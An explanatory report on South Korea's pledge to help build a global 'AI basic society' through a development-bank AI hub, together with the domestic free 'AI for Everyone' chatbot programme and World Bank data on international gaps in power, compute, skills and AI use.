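# South Korea's Pledge to Help Build a Global "AI Basic Society"

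## What the finance minister pledged in Seoul

On 20 October 2026, Lee Hyoung-il, South Korea's finance minister, told a World Bank summit in Seoul that his government was working towards a "global AI basic society". The government uses "AI basic society" to describe its domestic aim of guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access to artificial intelligence. Lee applied this aim to countries as well as people. He planned to achieve it mainly through a cluster of AI centres in South Korea, run with international development banks.

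The English wording comes from the news agency Yonhap, whose dispatch ran in The Korea Herald as *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). Lee said the cluster, or "hub", was meant to let every country and every person share in what AI offers, and so to "realize a global AI basic society". *이형일 "韓 경험·역량 바탕 개도국 AI 전환 파트너 될 것"* (서, 2026), published in the business daily Financial News, gives a fuller account in Korean. In the Korean sentence, the government "is pursuing" the hub, and a society that leaves out no country and no person (어떤 국가도, 누구도 소외되지 않는) is the hub's purpose. A closer English version would be "in order to bring about such a society, we are setting up a hub".

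"Pledge" is a slightly strong word for what Lee said. It comes from the headline, and the statement that South Korea "will help build" the global society is Yonhap's summary, not a quotation. Lee used even softer language about partnership, saying that South Korea "wishes to become a partner for developing nations in their AI transformations". Strictly speaking, he reported on a project already under way and gave the global society as the reason for it.

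Lee is a career official. *이형일 경제부총리 후보자···정권 넘나든 '거시경제통'* (권, 2026), a profile on the news site Newsway, describes him as a macroeconomist who handled major economic policy whichever party was in power. He became first vice minister of finance in June 2025, after President Lee Jae-myung's government took office. On 30 August 2026 the president nominated him for finance minister, a post that carries the rank of deputy prime minister. A parliamentary committee questioned him on 15 September and adopted its report two days later with the consent of both sides, although the opposition's lead member complained that many concerns remained unsettled, according to *국회 재경위, 이형일 재경부 장관 후보자 '인청보고서' 채택* (라, 2026). He had been minister for little more than a month at most when he spoke at the summit.

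The phrase "AI basic society" predates the finance minister's tenure. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the government's AI action plan, lists "contributing to a global AI basic society" as one of its three main lines of policy and dates that choice to the launch of the national AI strategy committee on 8 September 2025. According to 박 (2026), in *李 ‘샌프란시스코 AI 선언’ 통해 “韓 대체불가 AI 공급망 핵심 국가로 도약”*, President Lee promised at an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026 that South Korea would do its part to spread the "philosophy" of the AI basic society. In the same speech, he said that the country's memory chips would make it an irreplaceable part of the world's AI supply chain. South Korea has therefore paired its offer to help other countries with its commercial ambitions from early on. In October, the finance minister tied the phrase to particular institutions.

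### The summit

The Global AI and Digital Summit is an annual World Bank event that began in 2024. The Seoul meeting was the first outside Washington, and South Korea's finance and science ministries hosted it with the Bank. About 900 people from some 160 countries came to the Grand Hyatt hotel, making it the largest summit so far by the finance ministry's count. Attendance was by invitation, but anyone could watch some sessions online.

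The summit ran for four days. On Monday 19 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital transformation, chaired a meeting of ministers and vice ministers responsible for digital policy. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* for ZDNet Korea, put the number of countries there at more than 50, including Mongolia, India and Kenya; a caption in 이데일리's *[포토] 과기정통부-세계은행, ‘글로벌 AI·디지털 서밋’ 개최* (2026) gives more than 60. On either count, well under half of the 160 countries sent a minister or vice minister. Their agenda covered wider digital access, AI in the public sector, and the conditions for a local AI industry. They agreed that international cooperation should keep developing countries and vulnerable groups from falling behind, which is close to what Lee said the next morning.

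A policy forum for governments, companies, international bodies and academics ran on the 20th and 21st, and Lee spoke on the first day. On the 22nd, foreign guests visited the state water company K-water and Seoul National University Bundang Hospital to see AI in use.

The World Bank had its own reasons for the event. In the description carried by eTrade for all's *Global AI and Digital Summit 2026*, the organisers ask how AI might help find jobs for the 1.2 billion young people who will enter the workforce in developing countries over the next 10 to 15 years. Much of the programme concerned what the Bank calls "small AI". The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit 2026* (2026) defines this as tools that suit a particular place, work in local languages and cope with a poor internet connection. An advice service for farmers that runs on a cheap phone would count. Such tools are much more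 modest than the frontier models that South Korea and others are racing to build, and they are what most of Lee's audience had come to discuss.

### The four means

Lee named four initiatives through which South Korea would act. The largest is the hub, which is to bring the AI cooperation centres of six multilateral development banks together in South Korea. Lee said the World Bank's digital and AI knowledge centre, which opened in December 2025 in Songdo, a district of Incheon, was leading the way. He also pointed to a World Bank fund for AI and digital projects, to which the South Korean government has contributed, and to the "K-AI package", the government's bundled offer of AI projects to developing countries, which he wants to fit to each country's needs. The Songdo centre and the fund already existed when he spoke, but the hub, which was central to the pledge, was still in preparation.

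A multilateral development bank is owned by many governments, which provide its capital. Their backing lets it borrow cheaply on the markets and lend to poorer member countries for roads, power stations or hospitals on better terms than they could get alone. It also gives grants and advice. The World Bank works worldwide, while the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank each serve a region.

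This is why an AI centre inside such a bank may matter more than its budget suggests. *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center* (Choi, 2026), a presentation by a senior economist at the Bank, describes the Songdo centre's task as turning South Korea's digital experience into practical solutions for World Bank operations. If that works, a small grant for a study or pilot can shape a much larger loan that follows.

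A trust fund is money that a donor gives a development bank to manage separately from the bank's own capital. The donor and the bank agree on the fund's purpose, and the bank runs the projects under its own rules. South Korea has financed one before, the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund. In a column for the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, Lee Byung-jong, a professor at Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul, credits that fund with "early promise" in carrying South Korean expertise into pilot projects abroad, but thinks the partnership needs more tangible successes. He calls the Songdo centre "a high-stakes experiment" for both sides.

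The third term is the letter of intent, a signed statement that two parties mean to cooperate, normally without binding either of them. At least one of the hub's planned centres began with such a letter. On 27 October 2025 Lee's predecessor, Koo Yun-cheol, signed one with Ilan Goldfajn, the president of the Inter-American Development Bank. According to the finance ministry's release, 기획재정부's *구윤철 부총리, 미주개발은행(IDB) 총재 면담* (2025), the letter covered AI, critical minerals and energy, and the two sides meant to use it as the basis for an AI hub in South Korea. Such a letter is a real step because it gives officials on both sides a mandate to work out the details, but they still have much to settle before a centre can be set up.

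Lee and Bae used the name "Global AI Hub" for different things, which makes the news coverage hard to follow. Lee used it for the development banks' cluster. The day before, in the same hotel, Bae had announced that a "Global AI Hub" would soon open, but he was describing a wider joint platform with international organisations to work on problems such as climate, health, food, jobs and refugees. 박 of ZDNet Korea lists nine such organisations as members, among them the International Telecommunication Union, the World Health Organization, the UN Development Programme and the UN refugee agency, together with five development banks. Lee's hub had six banks and, in press accounts, no UN agencies.

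These are two linked projects. The development-bank hub is a group of AI centres that six development banks are to run in South Korea. The UN-agency hub is a planned campus where UN agencies would develop and share AI tools. The UN-agency hub has the better official claim to the name "Global AI Hub", but officials use the name for either project and sometimes for both together, so readers have to check which organisations a news story lists to tell which it means. It is unclear from the coverage whether Bae mentioned five banks and Lee six because one was added late or because they counted differently.

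### From recipient to donor

Lee said South Korea had once depended on foreign aid and, on its way to becoming a donor, had seen technology change its economy and its people's lives. For that reason, he said, the country was offering to go through the AI transformation together with countries now in the position it was once in.

South Korea joined the World Bank in 1955, two years after the fighting in the Korean War stopped. In *Keynote address by Anna Bjerde, World Bank Managing Director of Operations*, Bjerde (2025) told business leaders at a summit in Gyeongju that the country was then one of the poorest economies in the world, with more than 60 per cent of its people living in extreme poverty. South Korea began lending to poorer countries in 1987, through a fund for development loans, and founded KOICA, an agency for grants and technical help, in 1991. In 2010 it joined the OECD's Development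 Assistance Committee, the main group of donor governments. Bjerde put its unemployment rate in 2025 at under three per cent and called the country "in many ways a model" of what the Bank tries to achieve.

South Korea's rise from poverty within living memory gives it a standing with developing countries that older donors lack. Its lessons for AI are less clear. Technology contributed to that rise, but so did land reform, mass schooling, export industries and large amounts of American money, and economists still disagree about how much each mattered. South Korean firms also learned to make the foreign technology they used, and then to compete with the people who had taught them. A country that adopts a Korean-built AI system for its hospitals may get better hospitals, but it will repeat South Korea's path only if its own engineers become able to build the next system. That depends on how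 each project handles training, data and ownership, and Lee did not go into this in his reported remarks.

### The meeting with Ajay Banga

On 19 October, the day before the speech, Lee met the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, at the government complex in central Seoul. According to accounts from the South Korean side, the two men agreed to use South Korea's AI experience in work with developing countries, then discussed subjects well beyond AI.

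Lee and Banga discussed how South Korea's experience in building nuclear reactors might give developing countries a steady electricity supply. This is relevant to AI because data centres need power around the clock, but South Korea is also one of the few countries that sell reactors abroad, and the World Bank had dropped its long refusal to finance nuclear energy only in June 2025. According to 서, Banga praised South Korea for having public finance, private money and technology together, and said he wanted South Korean companies to invest much more in developing countries. Lee and Banga also agreed that industrial growth should lead to jobs and opportunities for young people.

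Banga had been just as frank about this earlier that day, when he met President Lee with the finance minister present. *李 "글로벌 AI 협력 심화되길"…세계은행 총재 "일자리 창출 논의"* (성, 2026) reports that Banga had come for the summit, but also to talk to the government and business people about creating jobs and attracting private money. Lee told him he hoped cooperation on AI would deepen, and said South Korea would try to contribute more to the Bank's work.

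Lee also asked for more South Koreans in senior posts at the World Bank. The Bank had appointed its first South Korean vice president, Sangbu Kim, in July 2024. On 6 November 2026, less than three weeks after the meeting, the finance ministry announced a second, Woochong Um, formerly of the Asian Development Bank (박, 2026, *세계은행 부총재에 엄우종 전 ADB사무총장…두 번째 한국인 선임*, Busan Ilbo). Appointments at that level usually take months, so Lee's request probably did not produce this one. The request does show that South Korea hopes to gain senior posts at the Bank from the relationship, as well as contracts for its companies.

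### No sum and no date

In the extracts published by the press, Lee did not give a total for South Korea's spending, a deadline for the hub, or a measure of progress toward a global AI basic society. He also did not say what a country would need to count as included, whether that is a fast connection, a share of computing power, a model that handles its languages, or trained people. A full transcript might fill some of these gaps, though a ministry would normally put a large sum or a firm opening date at the top of its press release.

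Lee mentioned only one target, the World Bank's goal of bringing digital access and opportunity to a billion people by 2030. He said South Korea's efforts were contributing to it, but did not say how many of the billion South Korea expected to reach.

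## "AI basic society" as a policy inside South Korea

Lee Hyoung-il did not specify what a country needs to count as included. The best guide to what the government has in mind is what South Korea has promised its own citizens. In the national AI action plan, "AI basic society" means a programme of social policy, from health care to retraining, for an economy that runs on AI. In the briefings of summer 2026, it mostly means a good, free AI service. That service is due to launch on 15 December 2026, while the social programme still consists largely of commitments to draw up further plans.

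### From basic income to basic society

Lee Jae-myung, president since June 2025, became known for giving 24-year-olds a small regular sum in vouchers for local shops, first as mayor of Seongnam and then as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. In 2022 he ran for president promising a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test and no work requirement. He lost narrowly. Afterwards he talked more about a "basic society", in which the community guarantees the essentials of life, whether as money or as services such as housing and health care.

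Lee saw AI as a way to pay for a basic society. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"* reports a video discussion from March 2025, when he still led the opposition. He argued that AI would raise productivity enormously, and that everyone could share the gain if the public owned part of it. If the people held 30 per cent of a company like Nvidia, he said, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. He wanted the guarantee to be a "safety mat" rather than a safety net. He also named a more modest goal of giving all citizens free access to generative AI.

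The government has so far built the free chatbot rather than the public shareholding. What people earn from a chatbot depends on what they can do with it, whereas a shareholding would pay a dividend that grows with the industry's profits, even to people who never use a chatbot.

In July 2025 a task force of the National Planning Committee, which drew up the new government's programme, met 12 times in two weeks to draft a vision of "AI for All", according to Hong (2025) in *Gukjeongwi Begins to Materialize AI National Agenda Planning and Policy Vision*. In a speech opening the national AI strategy committee on 8 September, the president called the aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI nations "a core survival strategy", according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). He warned that a country that hesitated would face technological dependence, industrial decline and deeper inequality.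 His first principle was AI that everyone can easily use, with the state making sure that the weakest do not lose out. He also wanted private firms to lead with state support, laws that favour AI, and growth in every region.

The top-three aim amounts to third place behind the United States and China, and South Korea is far behind both. In *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책* (2025), Jang Ji-yeon, a labour economist at the Korea Labor Institute, cites a count for 2024 of 40 notable AI models from the United States, 15 from China and one from South Korea. South Korea's private AI investment that year was about an eightieth of the American figure. These numbers are old by the standards of the field, and the government has since put a lot of money into domestic models.

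South Koreans are much stronger as users of AI. In a Bank of Korea study that Jang cites, 51.8 per cent of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, about twice the American share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the country his company's second-largest market. When the government decided to give AI to everyone, many South Koreans were already using it, but too few were using Korean AI. This explains much of how the government designed the programme.

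The race has also made the government unwilling to slow down. In September 2026, as other countries debated the pace of AI, Science Minister Bae distinguished between AI leaders who choose to slow down and a country that is still catching up. According to the Chinese portal ifeng's *韩国副总理：不能放缓AI发展* (2026), he said South Korea could not slow down now, though he promised to move more safely as well as faster.

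### The action plan for 2026–2028

The strategy committee and the science ministry published the final action plan in February 2026, after about 100 meetings and a round of public comment. Besides the global AI basic society, the plan's policy axes are building an AI industry and spreading AI through the economy and government. The three axes contain 12 strategies, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a ministry and a deadline. Four-fifths of the deadlines fall before the end of 2026.

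Only two of the strategies belong to the global axis. One, despite the axis's name, is almost entirely domestic: 16 tasks on the AI basic society. The plan defines this as a society in which everyone enjoys the benefits of AI and technical progress drives inclusion. It covers seven fields (labour, welfare, education, finance, culture, safety and the environment), so it goes well beyond access to a service. The other strategy has three tasks on global AI initiatives. The main commitments under the two are these:

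| Commitment | Lead ministry | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan for the AI basic society | Science | Draft by June 2026, final by December 2026 |
| Plan for an Asia-Pacific AI hub district and AI centre | Science | June 2026 |
| AI officers at selected embassies | Foreign affairs | June 2026 |
| Bills to let agencies offer welfare before people apply for it | Welfare; climate | September 2026 |
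| Public "AI lab for everyone" to work on social problems | Science; interior | September 2026, with five sites by December |
| Study of AI's effect on lifetime work, income and assets | Finance | December 2026 |
| Strategy for taking Korean AI firms abroad | Industry | December 2026 |
| Plan for a global alliance to spread the AI basic society | Science; foreign affairs | March 2027 |
| Compensation system for income and opportunities lost to technological change | Labour | June 2027 |
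| "Basic rights" in technology written into law | Science | December 2027 |
| Nationwide services in the seven fields | Science | March 2030 |

Many of these commit a ministry to producing a document. The wording is also weaker where it involves money for individuals. The finance ministry is to discuss a long-term plan for jobs and welfare by the end of 2027, and then "review" whether to adopt it. The labour ministry's compensation system is worded more firmly and is the closest the plan comes to paying people who lose out, but the plan gives no rate or source of funds for it.

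The plan divides international partners into two groups. With the United States, the European Union and other like-minded countries, South Korea wants joint research, joint ventures and joint entry into third markets. With South-East Asia and the global South, it wants exchanges, seminars and AI projects for local problems such as climate, health and disasters. The industry ministry's task is to strengthen cooperation with countries whose digital infrastructure is weak, and South Korea's influence over them, while taking an early lead in the world AI market. The three global tasks don't include development banks, which became the centrepiece of the finance minister's speech eight months later.

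Progress is hard to judge. The committee gave a public account of its first year on 8 September 2026, which Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* summarises. It had helped produce a plan for employment stability and a strategy for basic medical AI, and in June it had launched a cross-ministry body on global AI governance. An online forum for public debate on AI, due that month under the plan, had yet to reach the prototype stage. The summary does not mention the implementation plan for the AI basic society, whose draft was due in June. The ministry may have been late with the draft, or the committee may have chosen to report more favourable news.

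### Compute instead of cash

Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, made the fullest case for the narrower promise in an essay he posted on Facebook on 21 July 2026, "In the AI era, the state organizes the market". Bahk (2026) reports his argument in English in the Korea Times article *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*.

Kim argues that AI will increasingly determine who gets to learn, work and advance, so the state has a responsibility to see that nobody is left out, and "access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right". He wants companies, not the state, to develop and sell AI. The government should help them overcome barriers they cannot overcome alone, then step back. By "AI basic society" he means guaranteeing every citizen a minimum amount of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. He distinguishes this from welfare, saying,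 "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce."

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. People also use cash productively when they buy laptops, pay for courses, or live on savings while they look for better work, and many people use chatbots for fun. Kim needs to show that free AI raises what people can earn, which depends on several conditions holding at once.

The free service has to be good enough for paid work, and its users have to know how to use it for that work. They also need jobs in which AI helps them rather than replaces them. Jang reports two estimates for South Korea. By one method, 15.9 per cent of workers are in jobs that AI could mainly augment and 9.8 per cent are in jobs it could mainly automate. By another, each group is about a quarter of all jobs. Even on the higher estimate, most workers are outside the group that stands to gain most directly, as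 are people who do not work because they are old, ill or caring for someone.

The hardest condition to meet is that the worker keeps the gain. Suppose a freelance translator charges 100,000 won for a job that takes ten hours, and with AI it takes five. If she alone has the tool, she can take twice the work and double her income. If every translator has it, clients will expect to pay less. If the price falls to 50,000 won, her clients and the economy are better off, but she has to find twice as many jobs to earn the same income. Universal access, which is the point of the policy, removes the advantage that access gives to any one person. In a salaried job, the employer may keep the gain instead. Jang notes that many studies expect AI to reduce labour's share of national income.

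Some of the studies Jang reviews also support Kim's side, finding that generative AI helps inexperienced and less skilled workers most, which suits a policy of inclusion. But an analysis of American payrolls up to July 2025 found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 6 per cent among people aged 22 to 25 and grew by more than 9 per cent among those aged 35 to 49. Access to AI is of limited use to young people who cannot get hired. Jang had found no study confirming job losses from AI in South Korea, though she attributes some of the decline in hiring young people there to firms' expectations of AI.

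Unlike free AI access, a basic income reaches people who cannot work, does not depend on skill, and keeps its value when wages fall. Recipients can also spend it on AI access or on rent, which free AI access does not readily cover. *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* (윤희정, 2026) puts the price of ChatGPT Plus at between 20,000 and 30,000 won a month, so a free equivalent is worth at most 360,000 won a year to someone who would otherwise have paid, whereas Gyeonggi's basic income gave 24-year-olds one million won.

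The better argument for giving people AI directly is that many would never pay to find out what it can do for them, and that agencies can build public services on a tool once everyone has it. This is a reasonable case for providing AI as a public utility, but a weak one for replacing income support with it. The action plan does not argue for that replacement, and it deals with lost income under separate tasks.

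### How AI for Everyone works

The AI for Everyone programme is meant to turn Kim's right into a service. Bae presented it at a government meeting on public finances on 13 July 2026, saying that people should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic. According to *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다* (정현정, 2026), the long-term aim is an AI agent for every citizen, software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

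Eight days later officials explained the rules to would-be bidders, and *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) published their answers. Each winner has to offer a general chatbot like ChatGPT and a public-service agent, which should find benefits a person is entitled to, check the conditions and eventually apply on the person's behalf. Bidders also had to propose a specialised agent. The ministry expected about ten bids. On 28 August it chose three consortia, led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app.

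The government's support starts with chips, and it set aside up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors for 2026. Under the scheme for three winners, the top-ranked consortium would get 256 and the others 128 each, though the split could be adjusted. Funding to run the services is to follow in 2027. The 512 chips are about one per cent of the 50,000 advanced processors that the action plan calls for the government to secure, at a minimum, by the end of 2028. They amount to about one chip for every 100,000 South Koreans. A chip can serve many people at once, and officials said 512 would be enough because the companies were building services on finished models, which takes far less compute than training new ones. The number would still be small if millions of people gave their agents long tasks.

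In return, the companies must provide the essential functions free and without a cap on use. Bahk reports that this duty continues after the state's chips run out. The companies can earn money from advertising, advanced features and specialised services. The guarantee therefore depends on where the ministry draws the line between essential and advanced. If only the paid version improves, a gap will open between paying and non-paying users even though everyone keeps their access. An official said that free access would remain as the services became more sophisticated, but this gives little assurance about the quality of the free version.

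The rules also favour Korean models. At least half of a service has to run on domestic models that meet the government's test of independence, and each consortium must use other Korean companies' models for at least 30 per cent. Consortia may use foreign models only where Korean ones struggle, for example in difficult reasoning or in handling images and sound. The effect of the 50 per cent requirement depends heavily on how the ministry measures it. If it counts queries, a company could comply by sending simple questions, such as those about the weather, to a Korean model and hard ones to a foreign model.

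KT's consortium, for example, has 17 members, including the search portal Daum, the model developer Upstage, the educational broadcaster EBS and the property site Zigbang (안, 2026, *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*). Upstage's larger model handles complicated documents and reasoning, while a smaller, cheaper one works out what the user wants. Someone planning a trip should be able to find a room, book it and get a reminder. For government benefits, the early version explains who qualifies and links to the official website, but it does not apply for the user.

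The ministry wants to add personal assistants in 2027 that help with money, study and retirement planning, and KT plans a single login across its partners' services in the first half of that year. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December 2026 that the finished form might not arrive until the end of 2027.

As of 5 December 2026, the service had not opened to the public. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the three consortia are making final checks under the brand "AI for all". The rules had called for a beta version from September, but at the start of December only people connected with the services were using one, according to 송 (2026) in the Busan Ilbo report *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. There are therefore no public usage figures yet, and no record of how the free service handles demand from the whole population.

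### Objections and the government's replies

Foreign competition is the most immediate problem. South Koreans already make heavy use of ChatGPT and its rivals, which also have free versions. Bae told the cabinet that another free service of the same standard would have no appeal, so AI for Everyone has to match what people pay for elsewhere. He said it had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign AI, a claim the public will soon be able to check. In his reported remarks he named neither the rival nor the test, and in July his officials had said that they cared less about benchmarks than about how good the service felt to users.

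Even if the figure is right, the preference for Korean models fits poorly with the language of rights, because people with money can buy the best model in the world while those who rely on the free service get whatever the domestic quota allows. The government responds that the programme has to build an industry as well as serve the public. 장 (2026), in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, contrasts it with the approach of other governments, which have tended to fund official information services, tools for civil servants or computing infrastructure separately. South Korea is offering its whole population unlimited domestic AI, and it needs those users to improve its models.

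The government may have to pay to attract users. An official said in July that the ministry might replace a company whose service drew very few users. By December the government was considering vouchers and a "data dividend" to increase competition and attract users, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). President Lee suggested the dividend to the cabinet, reasoning that people should get something back because their use makes the service smarter. The proposal loosely resembles his idea about 30 per cent of Nvidia, but it would mainly benefit heavy users, who are least in danger of exclusion, whereas a dividend on shares would go to everyone. It also fits poorly with Kim's idea of a state that clears the way for the market and then steps back.

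The sharpest official criticism on cost is that AI for Everyone overlaps with other projects. The National Assembly Budget Office, which examines spending for parliament, has listed it as similar to two others: an integrated platform for public enquiries, and an "AI secretary" for citizens that the interior ministry runs with Kakao and the search company Naver. Kakao is therefore helping to build public AI agents for two ministries. The opposition has made a stronger criticism of a separate science ministry team that is supposed to build AI services itself, calling the programme a waste of taxes. 서효빈 (2026), in *야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*, reports that this team sought 26 specialists and was likely to end up with seven. The opposition wants to cancel the team's entire 6.8 billion won running budget for 2027. Bae's plan to gradually bring the government's other public AI services into AI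 for Everyone would partly address the complaint about overlap, if the other ministries cooperate.

Privacy will matter more as the agents do more, because applying for a benefit requires a user's income, family and health records, while explaining one requires little personal information. Under the rules, the companies hold the data and are responsible for leaks and errors. They may use the data to improve their services if the user consents or if they remove identifying information, and the ministry says it will watch closely. 이구순 (2026), in *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시*, calls for clear standards so that people can see which permissions they have given an assistant and which official records it has used.

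KT has responded cautiously. *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥* (안, 2026) reports that its service will start by showing people how to complete a form and will avoid entering most personal details for them. A Daum executive in the consortium admitted that the AI might misunderstand someone and book a room they did not want, and said the testers would look into it. This restraint is sensible, but it delays the part of the programme that would help most, which is filling in official forms for people who struggle with them.

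### Two hundred citizens

A broader worry is that the government, which once talked about guaranteeing the essentials of life, will guarantee only access to a chatbot. The government's best reply is that the presidential Committee for Basic Society, which held its launch ceremony in April 2026, is working on the rest. Its vice chair, Kang Nam-hoon, is an economist who campaigned for basic income for years. In September the committee asked 200 citizens what a basic society should look like in the age of AI, with income security, basic services, jobs, funding and reinvestment on the agenda.

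Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes how the panel was designed. The organisers recruited people aged 15 and over by dialling random telephone numbers, and balanced the panel by sex, age and region. They reserved half the seats for people aged 15 to 34, reasoning that the young will live with the consequences longest. That age group makes up only about a quarter of the eligible population, so older people, who are more likely to have trouble with AI, were underrepresented. From 9 to 18 September, the members studied briefing papers and online lectures and put questions to experts. They then met on 19 and 20 September at Seoul National University's Siheung campus. The committee planned to track how their views changed during the process.

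The panel's job was to identify issues for policy, and the organisers deliberately did not divide it into sides for and against a proposal. This suits a subject on which most people have no settled opinion, but it makes a clear verdict less likely on difficult choices, such as whether to spend the next trillion won on compute or cash payments. In October a smaller group of 20 panel members and 20 experts was to turn the discussion into concrete proposals, which it would deliver to the committee in November. The proposals do not bind any ministry, so the committee planned to negotiate with the ministries over them, work the results into new policies, and consult the public again if necessary.

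## How far apart countries are in access to AI

South Korea can begin its guarantee with a chatbot because nearly all its people already have electricity, a phone and a fast connection. In much of the world, a free chatbot would reach only people who are already fairly well off. AI is useful to a farmer in Mozambique only if she has electricity and a signal, a data centre somewhere can run the model, the model works in her language, and she knows what to ask it. Countries differ on all of these requirements, but much more on some than on others.

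Most of the figures in this section come from two World Bank publications that came up in Lee Hyoung-il's talks with Ajay Banga. *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the Bank's main annual study, came out in August and covers AI in low- and middle-income countries, where 6.8 billion people live. *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) covers the developing economies of South Korea's own region. The Bank sorts countries into four groups by average income: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. South Korea is high-income, and "developing countries" here means those in the other three groups.

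### Power and connections

According to the Bank, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024, and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. These figures are useful because many governments would put AI in schools first, but they don't measure access at home, and a school with "regular" power may still lose it for hours at a time. TechNode Global reports that the Asian Development Bank places South Korea near the global frontier in digital infrastructure, along with Japan, Singapore and a few others.

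*IDA in Focus*, a presentation by Illango Patchamuthu, a director in the World Bank's digital and AI department, reports that more than 3 billion people in low- and middle-income countries do not use the internet. Only 228 million people in those countries live outside broadband coverage, so well over nine in ten of those offline live within reach of a signal. Cost is one reason they are offline, because 2.9 billion people cannot afford even an entry-level device. The World Bank aims to reach a billion people by 2030, which would cover about a third of those now offline if the target counted only them.

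Coverage figures include everyone within reach of a signal, however slow or expensive it is. Phone ownership figures can also mislead, because many people in poorer countries own a basic mobile phone but not a smartphone. This is one reason the Bank favours "small AI" that works through a voice call or a text message.

### Compute

The gap in computing power is much wider. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a summary of its regional reports from October 2026. Per person, that is about a thirtieth of the world average. Only 5 per cent of the region's data centres can handle AI work. The World Bank projects that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will make $775 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than Argentina's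 annual output.

These figures show where the machines are, which is a poor guide to who can use them. A developer in Nairobi can rent computing time from a data centre in Europe, while a data centre in Malaysia may mostly serve customers abroad. A better indicator would count the computing time that a country's people and firms use, wherever the machines are. That would probably narrow the measured gap but not close it, since renting requires a good internet connection and foreign currency.

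### Skills

In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 per cent of 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. A chatbot that talks can partly overcome this barrier, but people who cannot read will find it hard to check its answers.

The Bank uses records from the data company Zeki, which tracks 658,000 leading AI researchers and inventors. From late 2011 to 2024, the United States had a net gain of about 197 of them a month. India had a net loss of about 200 a month, and South Korea, which is offering to train others, had a net loss of 11. The American net gain fell from about 325 a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The data exclude China, a serious omission because Chinese companies make some of the most widely used open models.

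To compare AI skills among workers who use AI but don't invent it, the Bank looks at online job advertisements. In the first half of 2025, the share of advertisements in which employers asked for AI skills was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. But this measures demand for skills rather than workers' abilities. It also misses most work in poorer economies, because more than half of all workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

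Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is more encouraging. India had more AI-related activity there in 2025 than any rich country in the Bank's sample except the United States, partly because India has so many people. Still, this shows that a country can have many AI developers long before it is rich.

Several organisations combine skills, infrastructure and institutions into a single readiness score. In *Bridging Gaps in Global AI Adoption*, a brief from a South Korean state research institute, Jeong Gon Kim (2026) reports that one of these scores correlates closely with countries' progress towards the UN's development goals. He concludes that general development is a foundation for AI readiness. That is probably true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because both measures depend partly on things like schooling and internet access. Kim considers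 digital infrastructure the most urgent need for countries in the two lower income groups.

### Languages and local conditions

AI models learn mostly from text in a few languages, so they tend to work less well in others. Researchers usually measure this by translating exam questions and comparing a model's scores across languages. These tests miss a lot, since a model can pass an American exam translated into Swahili and still misunderstand how a Tanzanian farmer describes a sick plant.

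The Bank asked 57 governments what held back their use of AI in public services. For services that deal directly with citizens, a lack of tools in local languages was among the main obstacles they named. Their answers reflect what officials think, and those officials may not have tried the latest models.

The Bank also collected cases in which a tool failed after moving to another country, often for reasons other than language. A system from the United Kingdom for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, an AI medical assistant recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from countries where tests are routine. These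 cases show that translating a tool is not always enough to make it work in another country, though the Bank's examples do not establish how common such failures are.

Models built for a region can help. SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, sometimes does better in those languages than the largest global models.

### Who actually uses AI

Results on actual use differ depending on whether studies use internet traffic or surveys. The traffic data show what share of internet users in each income group had started using ChatGPT by April 2025. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States in 2026. Its regional reports also compare particular countries. The Nation's *World Bank cuts East Asia and Pacific 2026 growth forecast to 4.2%* (2026) includes one such comparison, of multinational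 companies' subsidiaries.

| What is measured | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who use ChatGPT | High income: nearly 25% | Upper-middle: 5.8%; lower-middle: 4.7%; low: 0.7% |
| Small firms (5–19 workers) that use AI chatbots | United States: about 25% | Average of the six developing countries: about 20% |
| Formal firms that use any AI | United States: 43% | India: about 23% |
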